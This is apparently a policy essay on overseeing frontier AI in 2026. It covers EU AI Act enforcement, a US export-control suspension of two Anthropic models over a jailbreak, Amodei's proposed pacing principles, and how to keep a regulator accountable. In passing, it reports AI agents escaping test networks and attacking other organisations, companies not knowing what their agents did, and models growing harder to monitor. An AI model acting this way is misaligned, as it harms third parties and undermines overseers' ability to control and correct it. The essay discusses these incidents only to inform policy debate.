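The European Union already has a regulator with most of these powers. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

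The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But unlike EU competition officials, officials enforcing the Act can't make surprise visits to a developer's offices.

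The maximum fine is large compared with some American proposals. A developer with annual sales of $40 billion could owe the Commission up to $1.2 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would take 60 days to reach that level. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year would cost the same developer about $91 million, or 0.2% of its sales, which it might well pay to keep a profitable model on the market.

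The Commission has used its powers cautiously. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills gives the date as 1 September and says more than 30 companies received requests. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. On 6 November, it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

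Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator with the power to demand information still can't get facts that the company never recorded. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

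Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts accept that view, the Commission could punish an escape but might struggle to inspect the test network beforehand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* mentions another possible argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

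Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. Some civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they call for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed, and for enough staff to check what companies declare about themselves.

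### How Washington suspended two models

The US government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it took two of the world's most capable models out of use within hours. Earlier that month, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal oversight of advanced AI. Amodei's essay calling for binding rules followed on 10 June.

Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, had raised concerns with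 the White House beforehand.

The department relied on its power over exports. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. This explains why the order, oddly, restricted access by nationality. Officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5 that an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left the jailbreak available to every American user.

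Anthropic argued that other models on the market carried the same risks and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The two sides negotiated for about two and a half weeks. Gadinis writes that Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July, after the federal government signed off.

The public has seen little of the government's evidence, so the government may have had good reason to worry, but the order was a poor model for a permanent power. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on administrative procedure, including its rules on court review, so a company has few ways to challenge one. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the move "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on chips for China. Allied governments, which had been using Mythos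 to find weaknesses in critical systems, also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

| Who has the power | Demand information | Test the model | Stop the model | Penalties | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes; judges can cancel or change a fine |
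| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Yes, about exports | No general power | Yes, by restricting foreign access | Civil and criminal | Very limited |
| California, under its 2025 frontier AI law | Safety plans and incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes; the state must sue |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | None | Not applicable |

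### Amodei's November principles

In his November essay, Amodei tries to describe a more orderly system. He argues that the risks of AI depend on how companies build it and how governments oversee it, so the right choices could make the risks "very small". He wants development to slow enough for safety work to keep up, but he rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes it can be built safely.

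His five principles would move most oversight to earlier stages. Under the first, developers would assess a model's risks each time they started training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. The second would require tests by government agencies or assessors they license. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a "well-defined administrative process". Under the third, embedded evaluators would check that a company's safeguards work as it describes. Together, these three would cover the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

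The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Developers already use models to write code and filter data. In the extreme case, a model might build its successor, which would then build the next one, with no human involvement. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. Today's models can't do it, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

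To keep developers away from that point, he proposes that they wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after finishing a much more capable model before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

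Making a developer wait before using a new model would delay that model's successor by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose the successor would take 120 days to build with the old model, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the developer could use the new model at once, the successor would take 80 days. Under a 60-day wait, the developer would do half of the work with the old model during the wait, then finish the rest with the new one in 40 days. The successor would arrive after 100 days, 20 days later than without the wait.

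The fifth principle would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safety had improved to match. An agency such as CAISI would set the levels, and Amodei gives no figures for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

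### Too slow or too fast?

Many safety researchers think the waiting period is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same forecasting model to superintelligence and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

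These figures are very uncertain, and they aren't independent of each other because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. But the reasoning behind them is simple enough to be convincing. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing AI could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two". A wait of 60 to 90 days doesn't seem likely to gain nearly that much time.

Lifland supports the government's power to block models, although he expects bitter disputes over its decisions. He would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research instead of relying on capability levels. He also wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

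Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the principles but asks who would judge the risk reports. A company that wanted to comply with the law without changing its behaviour could probably write an acceptable report. He points out that Anthropic has one safety document for California's law and another for its own policy.

One practical advantage of the waiting period is that evaluators could check compliance by looking at which model a company's researchers were using, without having to decide whether the model was dangerous. Congress would still have to define a "much more capable" model so that a developer couldn't avoid the wait by dividing one big advance into several small ones. Developers could also abuse the exemption for safety work, because methods that make a model easier to control often make it more useful.

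Other critics think Amodei would give the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks Amodei worries at length about whether AI will behave well and hardly at all about whether the officials overseeing it will. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and then use them to keep out competitors.

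The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a response to the September essay, raises the same worry about competition. It also notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but GPT-2 could not break into another company's computers, which several models did in 2026, so the 2019 mistake is a weak guide to the current risk. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, which would protect most start-ups, though not one close to catching up with the leaders.

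Le Pogam's worry about the officials is harder to answer.

### Who can fire the regulator?

American agencies used to have some protection from the president because the law limited the reasons for firing their leaders. A commissioner could rule against the president's friends and keep the job. In 1933, President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy disagreements, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress could impose such a limit, and Congress later gave similar protection to the leaders of many other agencies.

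President Trump fired another member of the same commission, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025. She sued, and the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Gadinis reads the ruling to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Congress could still give an AI commission five members and staggered terms, but the president could fire any of them for refusing to approve a favoured company's model.

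Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, applies this to proposals from across the political spectrum. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet agency, Senate Republican leader John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants a body like FINRA that reports to a Treasury official. Under all three plans, the president could fire the federal official in charge.

He would copy accounting instead. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. It was more or less a club until the SEC refused to accept its rules unless it changed. A new board replaced it in 2001, and the members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has had one power over the board, a veto on appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require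 the board's standards. An AI board could write the rules for frontier developers, and independent auditors could check whether each developer followed them.

A board of this kind would be much harder for a president to control, and it would give officials a written standard to cite. But it could not take a dangerous model out of use. In American accounting, the SEC enforces the standards, and in Gadinis's view the president controls the SEC too. Good standards didn't prevent fraud at the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid huge debts before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a separate body to inspect auditors.

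Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, distrusts central control more generally. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He compares governments that want to restrict AI to Pope Alexander VI, who in 1501 called for full control over printing presses because they could spread harmful books. Naam wants many competing companies and open-weight models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and different AIs can check one another.

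Naam is right that a power to block models could become a power to decide who may use AI, and the June order showed how quickly officials might use it. But a regulator doesn't have to create a monopoly. The FAA certifies aircraft from rival manufacturers, and an AI body could approve many models while refusing one. The disagreement depends mainly on how much damage a single model could do. If the worst outcome is a wave of cyberattacks, wide access may help defenders more than attackers. If one model could help cause a pandemic, competitors with good models might not be able to stop it in time. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed a model by itself could pose a real risk of extinction.

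### Making a powerful body answer for its decisions

Congress can't easily restore the protection that *Slaughter* removed, but it can make the power harder to misuse. It should start by requiring each order to state in writing what the developer must fix, as an airworthiness directive does, along with the danger and the evidence for it. American courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so officials couldn't block a model to punish a company and then justify it with a safety argument invented later.

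Emergency orders should also expire unless someone outside the agency renews them. For example, an official could suspend a model for 14 days, but would have to give the developer written reasons within two days and persuade a judge before extending the suspension. This would protect the public immediately if the danger were real, and limit the developer's loss to two weeks of sales if the official were mistaken or acting from spite. Congress would also need to state clearly that courts can review an AI agency's orders, so that officials can't avoid review by acting under export law.

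An appeal panel with technical members could resolve most disputes faster than a court. Judges would still make the final decision, and they could examine evidence in private if it is too sensitive to publish. They may struggle with disputed test results, but they can tell whether an agency followed its own procedure and treated similar companies alike. The agency may also have to go to court to impose some fines, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud.

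Fixed terms protect commissioners less than they used to, since a president can cut them short. They still help a little, because firing a commissioner at least leads to a public argument if the law requires the Senate to confirm a replacement.

Appeals mostly protect developers. A company whose model the agency blocks will quickly hire lawyers to challenge the decision, but the people a dangerous model might harm won't know that the agency has approved it, or why. The body should therefore publish its approvals as well as its refusals, with a summary of the tests and any disagreement among its staff, so that outsiders can check its decisions.

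Congress also has its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The office could regularly review an AI regulator's files and report whether companies close to the White House were getting easier treatment, though it can't block a model or overrule an agency. State governments are another check because the president can't fire their officials, which is a good reason to let state laws go further than the federal one.

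The European Commission also faces political pressure. It is an executive body that also negotiates trade, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Bloomberg noted that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. A company can ask the EU's courts to overturn a decision against it, but the public has a much harder time challenging a decision not to act.

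### The next Congress

Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the Congress that begins in January 2027. But every pending bill expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors of the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts will have to reintroduce them.

Supporters of a regulator will also need Republican help. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who opposes a new regulator, can veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Some Republicans might agree to a compromise, since Thune wants an office with the power to block models, and Celeste Maloy and Jay Obernolte have sponsored AI safety bills with Democrats. They could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto.

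Democrats also disagree among themselves about who should test models and whether to ban superintelligent AI altogether. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the government to try eventually to control the speed of AI development. He warns that there is no agreement on what "pacing" means or how to enforce it, and that legislators may rush to adopt a flawed method if no one prepares a better one.

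Anthropic could influence the outcome. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Yet according to Common Dreams, the draft the company circulated in October would have restricted the government's power to block models unless they posed an imminent catastrophe.

The new majorities' committees don't need Trump's signature to subpoena documents or question officials and company executives under oath. They could find out, for example, what evidence the Commerce Department had when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, who had asked it to act, and what Anthropic agreed to in return for getting its models back.
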